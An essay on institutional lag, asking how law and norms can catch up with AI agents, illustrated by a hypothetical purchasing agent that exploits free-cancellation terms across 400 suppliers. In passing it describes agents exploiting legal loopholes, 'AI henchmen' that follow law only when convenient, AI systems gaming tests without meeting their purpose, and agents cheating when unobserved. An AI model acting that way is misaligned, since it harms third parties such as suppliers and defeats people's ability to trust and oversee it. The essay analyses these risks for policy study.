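# Institutional Lag When AI Agents Act Faster Than Norms Can Form

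## What the lag is and what rules have to do

Institutional lag is the time between the appearance of a new kind of conduct and a settled, known and enforced rule about it. Railways, in vitro fertilisation and the internet each produced one. The lag now matters for artificial intelligence because companies have begun to deploy AI agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent can place an order or send a message in seconds, while courts, legislatures and trade customs take months or decades to settle which conduct to permit.

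Suppose a retailer gives a purchasing agent a budget and tells it to choose suppliers on price, quality and delivery record. The agent finds 400 suppliers of cardboard boxes that let customers cancel free of charge within an hour. It orders the full quantity from every one of them, compares the delivery dates they confirm, keeps the best order and cancels the other 399, for which the suppliers have already set aside stock. The retailer's instructions don't cover this. The suppliers wrote their cancellation terms for human buyers who change their minds, but on a plain reading the terms allow it. The trade has no custom against it either, because no human buyer could place 400 orders in a minute and nobody has had reason to object.

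A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that members of a group uphold by penalising breaches, formally or informally. If suppliers began closing the accounts of retailers whose agents place orders expecting to cancel them, and expected one another to do the same, the box trade would have a norm against the practice. Law consists of the rules that public bodies such as legislatures, agencies and courts make and can enforce. Here a lawyer might argue that the practice breaches a general duty of good faith, and the opposing lawyer would rely on the written terms. Once a judge accepts one of these arguments and later judges follow the decision in similar cases, it is a precedent. The company that runs the online marketplace could act much sooner and ban multiple orders by the afternoon. That would raise the question of its legitimacy, which can mean either that the company has the right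 to make binding rules for the trade or that buyers and suppliers believe it does.

Any rule on mass ordering would have to make clear in advance, to both retailers and suppliers, which orders will bring a penalty, so that suppliers all penalise the same conduct. A predictable rule also reduces litigation, because people who can guess what a judge would do tend to settle. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland describes law as a matching of principles to facts, and warns that lawmakers who misunderstand the facts will choose unsuitable principles. Some delay is therefore justified, because someone should find out what mass ordering costs suppliers before anyone bans it, caps it or puts a fee on it.

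### The stages of the lag

After the first night of mass ordering, a working rule takes several steps. Someone has to notice the conduct, and someone with authority has to decide what to do about it. Those bound by the decision then have to learn of it, and someone has to enforce it. A delay at any of these stages can hold up the rest.

In the box trade, the pattern is hard to notice because each supplier sees only one cancelled order, which is ordinary. Only someone who can compare the records of many suppliers will see it. Someone then has to complain to a body with the authority to rule on it. After the decision, retailers have to learn of it and change the instructions they give their agents, some of which will still be running on last year's. Someone also has to check that retailers comply, because otherwise a ban will not hold for long.

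Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes a food safety law that took decades to change after its flaw was noticed. In the Delaney Clause of 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators assumed that carcinogens were rare, but evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the clause, which it did in 1996. Better monitoring would not have shortened this lag, because the delay came from regulators' lack of authority to change the rule.

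### The speed gap and the novelty gap

The term "lag" is used for two different problems. One is a speed gap, in which conduct outpaces the enforcement of a clear, known rule. Suppose the law forbids the retailer to buy from firms under sanctions, and its agent places 3,000 such orders overnight, before a compliance officer comes to work. Remedies include spending limits, logs that a person or a program checks as orders go out, a way to halt the agent, and penalties large enough for the retailer to care.

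In a novelty gap, nobody has settled a rule. Mass ordering is an example, and faster monitoring would only reveal sooner that the question is open. Closing the gap requires a body with the authority to decide on a rule, enough facts to decide sensibly, and a way to publish the decision.

Confusing the two leads to bad remedies. When a marketplace automatically blocks mass orders, whoever set the threshold has made a new rule, perhaps without being asked to, though the marketplace may think it is only enforcing one. The opposite error is to call for new legislation after a clear breach of an existing law, and to spend years on a question that law had already answered.

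The gaps do make each other worse. The number of times a practice occurs before a rule takes hold is roughly its rate multiplied by the length of the lag. If ten human buyers each used a laborious version of the ordering trick once a month, a lag of 400 days would allow about 130 instances. If 200 retailers run agents that each do it 50 times a day, the same lag allows four million. By this estimate, halving the rate helps as much as halving the lag. A temporary cap on how often agents may do something unusual can therefore allow more time for a slow decision, though somebody still needs the authority to impose the cap. The estimate also leaves out entrenchment. After four million instances, retailers will depend on the practice for their margins and will fight to keep it.

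### Earlier accounts of law falling behind

The sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He held that in modern societies material things (machines, factories, raw materials) usually change first, and the customs and laws adapted to them change later. In one of his examples, he reckoned that the United States had needed a forest conservation policy since some time after the Civil War, but Americans kept felling trees as though the supply were endless until about 1904, a lag of at least 25 years. One cause of delay he listed was that most state legislatures of his day met only every second year. Another was that the people who felt the need for a change often lacked the power to make it. Workers suffered the industrial accidents, for example, but representatives of the whole population had to vote for accident compensation.

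Ogburn's contribution was to treat the lag as an interval with a start and an end, and to ask what delays the end. The start is the weak part of this account, because to date it he had to judge when the old policy ought to have changed. Another sociologist, C. Wright Mills, complained in 1959 that such talk disguises value judgements as statements about a sequence in time. Measuring the lag from when the conduct first appears avoids most of this difficulty, but the lag is then only a duration, and whether a long one did harm has to be judged separately.

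David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, added in 1980 that acting early has drawbacks as well. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it means that the shortest possible lag is not always the best one. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), technology-policy researcher Adam Thierer tied it to the "pacing problem", the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. Thierer reads the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies pre-emptively. That reading is hard to reconcile with Collingridge's own remedy, which was to proceed by trial and error, keeping technologies flexible and decisions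 decentralised so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them quickly.

Marchant describes the pacing problem as technology accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. He distinguishes rules that assume a static world from institutions that have become slower to act. His example of a static rule is the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act. Congress tied a graduated scale of duties for polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. He illustrates institutional slowness with legislatures that act only when rare opportunities arise, often after a disaster, and with the growing amount of analysis that US agencies must complete before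 issuing a rule. He grants that scholars dispute how much this analysis has slowed rule-making.

His evidence for acceleration is less convincing than his examples of bad rules. It consists largely of counts of transistors, patents, DNA sequences and internet hosts, but doubling the number of transistors does not double the number of open legal questions. He also concedes that some delay is useful. Juries in the silicone breast implant litigation had to decide whether the implants were safe before adequate data existed, and in 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology.

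Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, because that implies the progress of each can be measured. She asks instead whether a technology makes new conduct possible, as in vitro fertilisation did and the electric can opener did not. Existing rules often cover new things without controversy. She recalls a Vermont justice of the peace, mocked by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought he could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Some legal scholars go much further, arguing that the general tools of the common law already cover most new technology and that the harm comes from hasty special statutes.

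Where new conduct does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses finds four distinct problems. The right-hand column below applies them to the box trade.

| Problem | Past case | Mass ordering of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| People want a special rule that does not exist | Governments required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation | Suppliers want a cap on simultaneous orders |
| Existing rules give no certain answer | Tennessee courts had to classify frozen embryos in a divorce | Lawyers disagree on whether good faith forbids it |
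| A rule covers too much or too little | An evidence rule for original business records excluded computer print-outs | Free cancellation protects conduct its authors never had in mind |
| A rule has lost its purpose or costs too much to enforce | Radar detectors helped speeding drivers escape detection | Staff cannot review thousands of orders an hour |

In the embryo case, the law was so unsettled that no legal research could have told the couple beforehand what their rights were. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. The court of appeals gave the former spouses joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and resolved the dispute by balancing the two parties' interests.

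Sorting the problems this way matters because they have different remedies. A judge can often resolve uncertainty with one ruling, but a special rule usually has to come from a legislature or an agency, and a poorly targeted rule has to be changed by someone with the power to amend it. These three problems are all novelty gaps. The speed gap appears only in the category of enforcement cost.

Better drafting only partly solves the problem. A careful lawmaker can reduce ordinary vagueness, such as by stating whether a ban on vehicles in a park includes roller skates. But the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that the world can always change in a way that makes clear wording unclear. Bennett Moses applies this to car brakes. A law that requires one type of brake favours that technology. Setting a maximum stopping distance instead would treat all existing brakes alike, but it would still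 exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A rule that suited every future car would have to be as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life", and manufacturers could not work out from that what to build. She concludes that keeping law current depends more on institutions that can keep making decisions (agencies, courts, law reform bodies) than on the wording of statutes.

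### Values in the agent or norms around it

The same limit applies to whatever a developer puts into an AI agent. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and most current methods try to instil the right values during training. For example, developers collect people's preferences, or write down principles and train the system to follow them. No list of preferences or principles settles the question of the boxes. "Treat suppliers fairly" helps the purchasing agent about as little as "preserve human life" helps a carmaker. The retailer can't solve this with longer instructions, since it did not foresee the situation either.

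Economists know this problem from contracts between people, which never cover every eventuality, so the parties fall back on outside laws and customs. Some researchers, including the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, want AI agents to do the same by working out, at the moment of acting, what the surrounding community would penalise, and adjusting. Hadfield calls the ability to read a changing set of norms and predict how others will judge and sanction one's acts "normative competence". The theory behind it is a model of group punishment by Hadfield and Barry Weingast. The approach is attractive because a community could change its rules without waiting for developers to retrain every system, and the community, not whoever trained the agent, would keep the power to decide.

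But normative competence helps only if the norms exist when the agent acts. A purchasing agent with perfect normative competence could read every contract, statute and judgment in the box trade and still find no answer, because the trade has none. It could stop and ask a person, but that gives up much of the speed the retailer wanted from an agent, and the purchasing manager who gets the question has no authority over the suppliers. It could forecast what a court would decide, as a lawyer does when advising a client. That is reasonable when two known arguments compete, but close to guesswork when nobody has yet considered the matter. Or it could fall back on its trained values, but then the developer who trained them has decided the matter after all.

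One lawyer's wrong forecast affects one client, but thousands of agents running on the same model are likely to make the same forecast at the same time. Mass ordering could then become the ordinary way to buy boxes before any court hears a case about it. A judge who looked to trade custom for guidance would find a custom that the agents had made.

Advocates of norms should admit that training has an advantage here, because trained values are present from the agent's first action, whether or not any institution has caught up. Norms can't entirely replace trained values, since an agent also needs some disposition to comply with the norms it reads. Hadfield and her co-authors accept that existing institutions will not be enough, and call for new ones that AI agents can consult and that work at the agents' speed and scale. If most of the delay in rule-making is queueing and paperwork, such institutions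 could be fast with little loss. But if the delay is mainly the time people need to come to expect the same thing of one another, faster institutions would announce rules sooner without producing norms.

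## Theory: why norms and precedents take time to form

A court or a marketplace can announce a rule instantly, but firms in a trade will act on it only when each expects the others to penalise breaches too, because a firm that punishes alone usually harms itself and changes nothing. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) built a mathematical model of how a group overcomes this problem. They deliberately left out police and other central enforcers, partly because medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California seem to have kept a legal order without them.

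### Punishment without police

The model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who repeatedly buy from the seller and pay in advance. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to save money on a delivery, for instance by switching to a cheaper carrier. Whether this wrongs the buyer depends on the buyer's circumstances. A shop with no spare stock may regard a day's delay as a breach of contract, while a shop with a full warehouse may not care. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can work out a buyer's private standards. A buyer can penalize the seller only by boycotting, which means skipping one round of purchases.

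In Hadfield and Weingast's (2011) model, only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller from cheating one of them. The working version of the article gives the exact conditions. Let P be the price, c the cost the seller saves by cheating one buyer, and δ the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A boycott by one buyer deters the seller if c is less than δP/(1 + δ), and a boycott by both does if c is less than 2δP/(1 + 2δ). The model covers values of c between these two limits. As an invented example, suppose the price is 100, the saving is 55 and δ is 0.9. The seller earns 45 on each honest sale, so losing one sale next round costs 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, which is less than the 55 saved by cheating. Losing both sales costs 81, which is more than the seller saves.

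B therefore has to give up a purchase because the seller cheated A, although B has no concern for A. This is difficult for two reasons. First, neither B nor the seller can tell what A would count as cheating, so the seller can't predict the penalty or avoid it. Second, once the seller has cheated, a boycott costs B money without undoing the harm.

A classification institution removes the first obstacle. This is the authors' term for whatever a group relies on to determine which acts are punishable. The institution publishes decisions or general rules that let the buyers and the seller all predict how it would judge a delivery. It needs no enforcement power, so village elders could fill the role as well as a supreme court.

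B's reluctance to boycott is harder to explain. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to B and an undeterred seller spoils one delivery in ten. B then makes 35 a round on average, which it gives up if it boycotts the seller for one round. Ending all the cheating would save B 15 a round, and at the same δ those future savings are worth 135 today. The institution will condemn only some of what B regards as cheating, but if it condemns at least 26 per cent, the protection is worth more to B than the skipped purchase.

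B also has to believe that the protection depends on its own boycott. In the model it does, because the others can't see how useful B finds the institution and judge by what B does. If B goes on buying from a seller the institution has condemned for cheating A, both A and the seller conclude that B has given up on the institution. They expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller goes back to cheating both A and B, so B joins the boycott to protect itself.

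The same reasoning suggests why a new institution is fragile. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will join in, the expected benefit of a boycott halves, and the institution has to condemn about 52 per cent of what B minds about before B will act. Until somebody breaks the rule, buyers cannot show one another that they are willing to punish, so confidence may take several breaches to build. That last point is an inference, since Hadfield and Weingast proved that such an order can hold together once it exists but left how it arises to later work.

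In the box trade the roles are reversed, and suppliers would have to boycott retailers that practise mass ordering. Losing one supplier out of 400 would hardly affect a retailer, so most of the suppliers would have to act, and each would turn away a paying customer based on a guess about what the others will do.

### Stability and adaptation

The arrangement holds only while buyers can predict the institution's verdicts. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain several features lawyers associate with the rule of law. Decisions have to be general, so that a buyer can work out how they apply to a delivery nobody has complained about yet. They have to be stable, because a buyer who makes a sacrifice to join a boycott today benefits later, under future verdicts. The reasoning has to be neutral, meaning that anyone who applies it reaches the same answer, because a verdict that varies with the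 judge's interests is hard to predict.

Clarity also helps buyers interpret each other's behavior. If buyers can read the same decision differently, they can't tell whether someone who stays out of a boycott has lost faith in the institution or honestly thinks the seller is innocent. Hadfield and Weingast suspect, but have not proved, that the arrangement can tolerate only a limited amount of this ambiguity, and that buyers would need several costly boycotts to learn what one would reveal if decisions were clear.

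None of this requires the buyers to be fair-minded, and the resulting order may be unjust. If a boycott by two rich buyers is enough to deter the seller, the institution can ignore wrongs done to a third buyer who is poor.

A group that has only customs must wait for behaviour to drift before its norms change. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought law remedies this by adding rules for changing the rules. A legislature can make seat belts compulsory on a fixed date, and people go on trusting the rest of the law. But an institution that changes its rules too often removes the reason to punish cheating. Suppose each round carries a 20 per cent chance of a change that makes the institution's verdicts useless to B. The future savings that were worth 135 are now worth about 39, and a boycott is worthwhile only if the institution condemns at least 91 per cent of what B regards as cheating.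 If the chance is 25 per cent, a boycott is never worthwhile.

This arithmetic measures time in rounds of trade, not days. If firms trade once a month, a rule that lasts 50 rounds has to stay in place for about four years. Agents that trade once a minute finish 50 rounds in less than an hour. In a market where only agents dealt with one another, rules could in principle change much faster than human law does and still give each agent a reason to uphold them. But people own the agents, bear the losses and have to know what the law is. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI systems that can draft law very quickly could produce new rules faster than people can find out about them.

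### How case law improves

Courts classify conduct as lawful or unlawful, but only in cases that someone brings to them. A precedent forms only if someone suffers a loss, traces it to a cause and sues, and the parties then don't settle, because a settlement produces no ruling. Usually one side must also appeal, and later judges must follow the result. The supply of precedents therefore depends on whether litigants think suing, settling or appealing is in their own interest.

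Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in separate 1977 articles that these calculations push case law towards efficient rules (rules that cost the parties least in total), even if judges have no such aim. An inefficient rule costs the losing side more than it benefits the winning side, so the losers keep challenging it. Priest also argued that inefficient rules raise the stakes of each dispute, which makes settlement less likely.

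A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. If judges decided every challenge by tossing a coin, an inefficient rule challenged every year would survive for two years on average, and an efficient rule challenged every ten years would survive for 20. In the long run the efficient rule would be in force about 91 per cent of the time, although no judge ever preferred it. But the process would take decades, and the first ruling would be as likely to be bad as good.

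The process also needs litigants on both sides who expect to face the same rule again. If only one side does, the law in Rubin's model drifts in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin 1982) cites a related argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that anyone studying legal change has to ask how easily people with an interest in it can mobilise support. Mass ordering seems poorly suited to this process. Retailers that profit from the practice will pay good lawyers to defend it, while each supplier has lost one order and may not think that worth a lawsuit.

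Later writers gave judges a larger role. The legal scholar Zywicki criticizes Rubin and Priest for explaining the law by litigants' demand for rules, and looks instead at the conditions under which courts supply them. He also thinks the common law has more recently moved away from efficiency. In their 2007 model, the economists Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that judges act on their biases. They compare overruling an earlier decision with distinguishing it, which means keeping the decision but limiting where it applies by pointing to a fact it did not consider.

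In the box trade, a judge who sympathises with retailers might hold that a free cancellation is always lawful. A later judge who sympathises with suppliers could keep that ruling but limit it to buyers who place a few orders at once. Although both judges were biased, the law now depends on two relevant facts instead of one. If the second judge had simply overruled the first, one bias would only have replaced the other. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that case law reaches fully efficient rules only under very special conditions, but that its evolution is beneficial on average under more plausible ones.

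This claim is more modest than Rubin's and Priest's, and it is easier to believe because it does not require judges to be neutral, though it does require their biases to differ. Opposite biases can offset each other over a run of cases, but a bias that every judge shares will remain. This is a reason to be careful about speeding up case law with automated judges. Kolt points out that legal AI systems are likely to run on a handful of underlying models, so their errors would be correlated. Many quick rulings from one model might therefore improve the law less than a much smaller number of slow rulings from judges who disagree.

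### Rules in advance or standards afterwards

Lawmakers can act before anyone litigates. In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed when they should fix a law's content in advance and when they should leave courts to work it out later. He called the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. A rule costs more to make because someone has to study the matter first. A standard costs more each time it applies, because people need advice on what it requires and courts have to investigate each case. A rule is therefore the better choice when the conduct is frequent, and a standard when it is rare.

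AI agents can quickly make rare conduct frequent. Suppose a good rule on mass ordering would cost $2 million to write and save $10 in legal advice and argument per order. The rule would pay for itself after 200,000 orders. At 50 orders a day, that would take about 11 years, so a legislature could reasonably leave the matter to the general duty of good faith. If agents raised the volume to 50,000 orders a day, it would take four days.

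Two things weaken the case for an early rule. Kaplow's argument depends on how often the conduct covered by a single rule occurs, and agents may come up with thousands of variants that are each rare. A rule written on the fourth day would also rest on only four days of evidence, whereas a court applying a standard two years later would know what the practice had cost suppliers. Precedent offers a middle course, because the first court to apply a standard does the expensive investigation and later courts can treat its answer much like a rule. The drawback is that harm can go unchecked until the first court rules.

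### Acts before the first ruling

Multiplying rate by lag again gives a rough estimate of how many times a practice occurs before the first appellate ruling on it. If a hypothetical practice occurs 50 times a day among people and 50,000 times a day among agents, and the ruling comes after 730 days, people will have done it 36,500 times by then and agents 36.5 million times.

The comparison makes the courts look too slow, because more acts should also bring a suitable dispute sooner. Suppose that one act in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that the parties are willing to appeal. Such a case would arise every 200 days among people, leaving 530 of the 730 days for the proceedings, and about every five hours among agents.

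| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Acts per day | 50 | 50,000 |
| Wait for a suitable dispute | 200 days | 5 hours |
| Proceedings up to the appellate ruling | 530 days | 530 days |
| Acts before the ruling | 36,500 | 26.5 million |

A thousandfold increase in activity has shortened the lag by about a quarter. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the 730 days is spent waiting for a dispute and how much on proceedings. If it were all waiting, agents would reach the ruling after the same 36,500 acts as people, in less than a day, and their speed would do no extra harm. Their speed would not shorten the lag at all if the whole period were proceedings. The assumed rate of one act in 10,000 ending in court may also be too high for agents. Suppliers may never notice the pattern, and if their software settles small claims automatically, millions of acts could pass without a ruling.

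A separate problem arises when new kinds of conduct appear faster than courts can rule on them. If people invent eight contested practices a year and the appellate courts can settle ten, the courts keep up. If agents raise the number to 40, the backlog grows by 30 a year. After five years, 150 questions are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 years for its turn. Shortening each case does not slow this growth unless the courts also settle more questions each year.

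Courts also have to replace old precedents. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as conditions arise that the judges did not foresee. If five of 100 precedents become obsolete each year, a court system that decides ten questions a year uses half its capacity to replace them. Agents that change how a trade works would make old precedents obsolete sooner and also create new questions for courts to decide.

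Broad rulings can slow the growth of the backlog. A decision that nobody may reserve goods without intending to buy them would cover boxes, hotel rooms and delivery slots. It would also commit the courts to a rule for hotels before they had heard from any hotel, and later judges might have to spend years narrowing it.

### What an agent can do before a rule exists

An agent that meets an unsettled question has to act before the question is settled. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that such questions are unavoidable, because the goal a designer gives an AI system is incomplete, as contracts between people are. In one of their examples, a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker given the same task and reward would walk around the vase, because everyone understands from norms outside the contract that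 this is part of the job.

Longer instructions can also conflict with one another. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a care robot that must call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If its user has fallen and refuses help, the robot must also wait four minutes before calling, out of respect for the user's wishes. When both happen at once, it can't follow both rules. The researchers found this conflict by using software that checks written rules against one another, and they suggest shortening the wait. Their tools can also test whether a set of rules prevents a particular harm, but only if someone has already identified and listed that harm.

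Outside norms are incomplete too, since general rules leave particular cases to be decided later. An agent could respond by avoiding any conduct that doesn't match an accepted practice. That protects third parties but blocks useful innovations, and if every agent did it, nobody would have a dispute to bring and the question would stay open. A more useful form of caution would be to try a new practice with five suppliers instead of 400, which limits the damage and still gives somebody grounds to complain.

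An agent that is unsure what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) wants can sensibly ask. Here, though, the agent is unsure what the retailer owes its suppliers, and the retailer has a stake in the answer because it gains from mass ordering while the suppliers lose. For the same reason, Hadfield and Weingast doubt that one buyer's private standards could serve as the common ones.

Having agents follow existing law is a more promising approach. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal acts even when a principal orders them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the principal. Earlier proposals relied on translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary,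 because current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language with some reliability.

They think the case for the proposal is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they put core criminal, constitutional and tort law ahead of niche regulations. They are unsure which other laws to include. They would also let an agent sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal.

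Such an agent would refuse to buy from a firm under sanctions at any hour, which makes law-following a good remedy for the speed gap. It is a weaker remedy for the novelty gap. No court has decided whether mass ordering breaches good faith, so a law-following agent could treat it as an acceptable legal risk and go ahead. Kolt objects more generally that lawmakers did not write human law with such agents in mind. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined an AI system with all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of maximizing profit legally. Schneier expected it to find loopholes, including some that humans could not understand.

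One possible answer is to build agents that respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt sees the appeal but considers it an open question whether anyone can do this. AI systems often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing what the test was for, so researchers would struggle to tell an agent that accepts the law's purpose from one that has learned to appear to.

Nearly everyone agrees that gross harm is wrong, so an agent's trained values may be enough to rule it out. But on a contested question like mass ordering, the suppliers had no say in those values. Kolt gives the example of the document that the AI company Anthropic calls a constitution and uses to guide the behaviour of its Claude models. The document lists five company employees and several Claude models as its authors. A court that settled the question would at least have to hear from a supplier.

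That leaves normative competence, or predicting what the community would punish, which Hadfield and her co-authors have formally defined. They describe a normative environment by a classification C, which labels each act in each situation as permissible or not; a sanctioning scheme σ, which describes how others respond to breaches; and a pattern of behaviour π*, in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it assigns probabilities to the possible ones and revises them as it observes sanctions. It is normatively competent to within ε if its expected result, averaged over those environments, is at most ε below a fully informed agent's.

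A competent agent could still cheat when unobserved without lowering its score, so the definition includes a second measure, sanction regret. This is the number of punishable acts, detected or not, that the agent commits beyond those in π*, with later acts given less weight. A skilled AI henchman would have a small ε and a large sanction regret.

Hadfield and her co-authors acknowledge that if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being penalized, ε cannot fall to zero, however capable the agent is. Delay makes this worse. An agent that places 50 mass orders a day and is first sanctioned after 30 days will have committed 1,500 breaches by then, and 200 such agents learning separately will have committed 300,000. The researchers hope that human rules have enough in common for an agent to infer many of them without breaking them. That seems plausible for fraud or bribery, which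 most communities condemn, but less plausible for conduct that no person has ever been able to carry out.

A stronger objection is that both measures assume a settled C, and the box trade has none for mass ordering. An agent's sanction regret for its 400 orders therefore has no definite value until somebody settles the rule. The same researchers propose Model Specification Institutions, which agents could query before acting. An agent could then learn the rule without breaking it, but only if the people who run the institution had already reached a verdict.

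## Legal records: how long courts, agencies and legislatures have taken

Official records date only some stages of the lag well. A government journal shows when an agency proposed a rule, but seldom when the regulated conduct began or when the people bound by the rule heard about it. Most measured durations therefore leave out the beginning and end of the lag.

### Workplace safety standards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it timed the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The average standard took 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took 19 years. GAO counted from when OSHA first told the public it was working on a standard to when the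 final rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On average, OSHA took 54 of the 93 months to publish a proposal.

This method makes the lag look shorter than it was. GAO starts counting in July 1977 for the scaffold standard, but workers were falling off scaffolds long before then. GAO also averaged only finished standards, which left out the silica dust rule that OSHA had been working on since 1997 and did not issue until 2016.

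Much of the time OSHA takes to issue a standard is spent collecting evidence. Courts have held that the agency must show, industry by industry, that employers can carry out a standard and afford it. Staff visit worksites to gather facts, usually only with the employer's consent. Designing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. After OSHA proposes a standard, it holds public hearings, where employers and unions can submit evidence and sometimes cross-examine witnesses.

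The quickest of the 58 standards shows the risk of cutting this work short. OSHA took 15 months to update its exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, finishing in January 1989. A federal appeals court struck down the whole update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each chemical.

Careful study does not explain the slowest cases, though. Scaffolds were not a new technology, yet the scaffold standard took 19 years, and GAO's Revae Moran could not find out why, as Safety+Health reported in *A delayed process*. Officials would put one rule aside to work on another, most often after a change of administration, and nobody recorded what had happened.

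Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine, and it may have set deadlines mainly where people already agreed that a rule was necessary. A deadline on a contested question would probably save less time.

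OSHA is unusually slow. *GAO Chief*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, reported from a Senate hearing that OSHA took 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and that the gap with some other agencies was even wider. An agency with a narrower subject and more cooperative firms could set a standard in much less than 93 months.

The figures are also relevant to Marchant's claim that legal oversight is slowing down. OSHA standards took an average of 70 months if finished in the 1980s, 118 months if finished in the 1990s and 91 months if finished in the 2000s. GAO found no clear trend. Part of the rise after the 1980s was unavoidable, because OSHA opened in 1971 and could not have finished a 19-year project before 1990. OSHA did finish fewer standards in the 2000s, with ten compared to 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s. That decline matters more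 for the size of any backlog than the average duration does.

OSHA can also act more quickly, without issuing a new regulation. Its founding statute requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and in 2009 OSHA cited a large retailer under this general duty after holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death. The duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so OSHA can apply it to new conduct at once.

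### A judge-made rule that did not settle

Courts publish no comparable timetable, since nobody announces that work has begun on a precedent. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, studied whether one judge-made rule ever became stable. They chose the economic loss rule, which limits claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in rain, the owner may be able to sue in tort for ruined furniture but must rely on the contract to recover the cost of refitting the windows.

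The researchers read all the state appellate decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 on the rule in construction disputes, 461 in total, and recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. They divided the exceptions into those that most states accept, such as fraud, and "idiosyncratic" ones that other courts had rejected on similar facts. Courts applied the rule in about 63 per cent of cases, a generally accepted exception in 25 per cent and an idiosyncratic one in 12 per cent.

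The idiosyncratic exceptions became rarer until the mid-1990s, when they accounted for about a tenth of cases, and then became more common again. If case law moves towards one efficient rule, as Rubin and Priest predicted, the exceptions should have disappeared. Niblett and his co-authors remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. New technology can't explain the reversal, because building methods had barely changed, but changes in the claims plaintiffs brought explain part of it.

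Thirty-five years without convergence is discouraging for anyone who expects courts to settle questions about agents soon, but the law can be predictable within each state even when states disagree. Colorado courts have consistently let homeowners sue builders in tort and Utah courts have refused, so a builder in either state can find out which rule applies. Florida is more worrying because its supreme court allowed a home buyer to sue an engineer for missing structural defects in 1999, after Florida appeal courts had rejected such duties in 1992 and 1998. The researchers expect less controversial rules to settle faster than the doctrine they chose, which lies on the disputed border between contract and tort.

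Appeals are a tiny minority of disputes. Niblett and colleagues reply that they recorded the rule each court stated, regardless of who won, so the selection of cases should not distort their picture of the doctrine. That is a good answer for the content of the law, but less so for practice in the building trade, because most builders and owners may have dealt with the matter in their contracts decades ago, leaving only unusual disputes to reach the appeal courts.

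### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented attempt to legislate for AI in advance. It bans a few practices and imposes heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed those duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
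| June 2024 | The European Parliament and national governments adopt it |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus becomes law |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; original start date for most high-risk duties |
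| December 2027 | New start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | New start date for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices |

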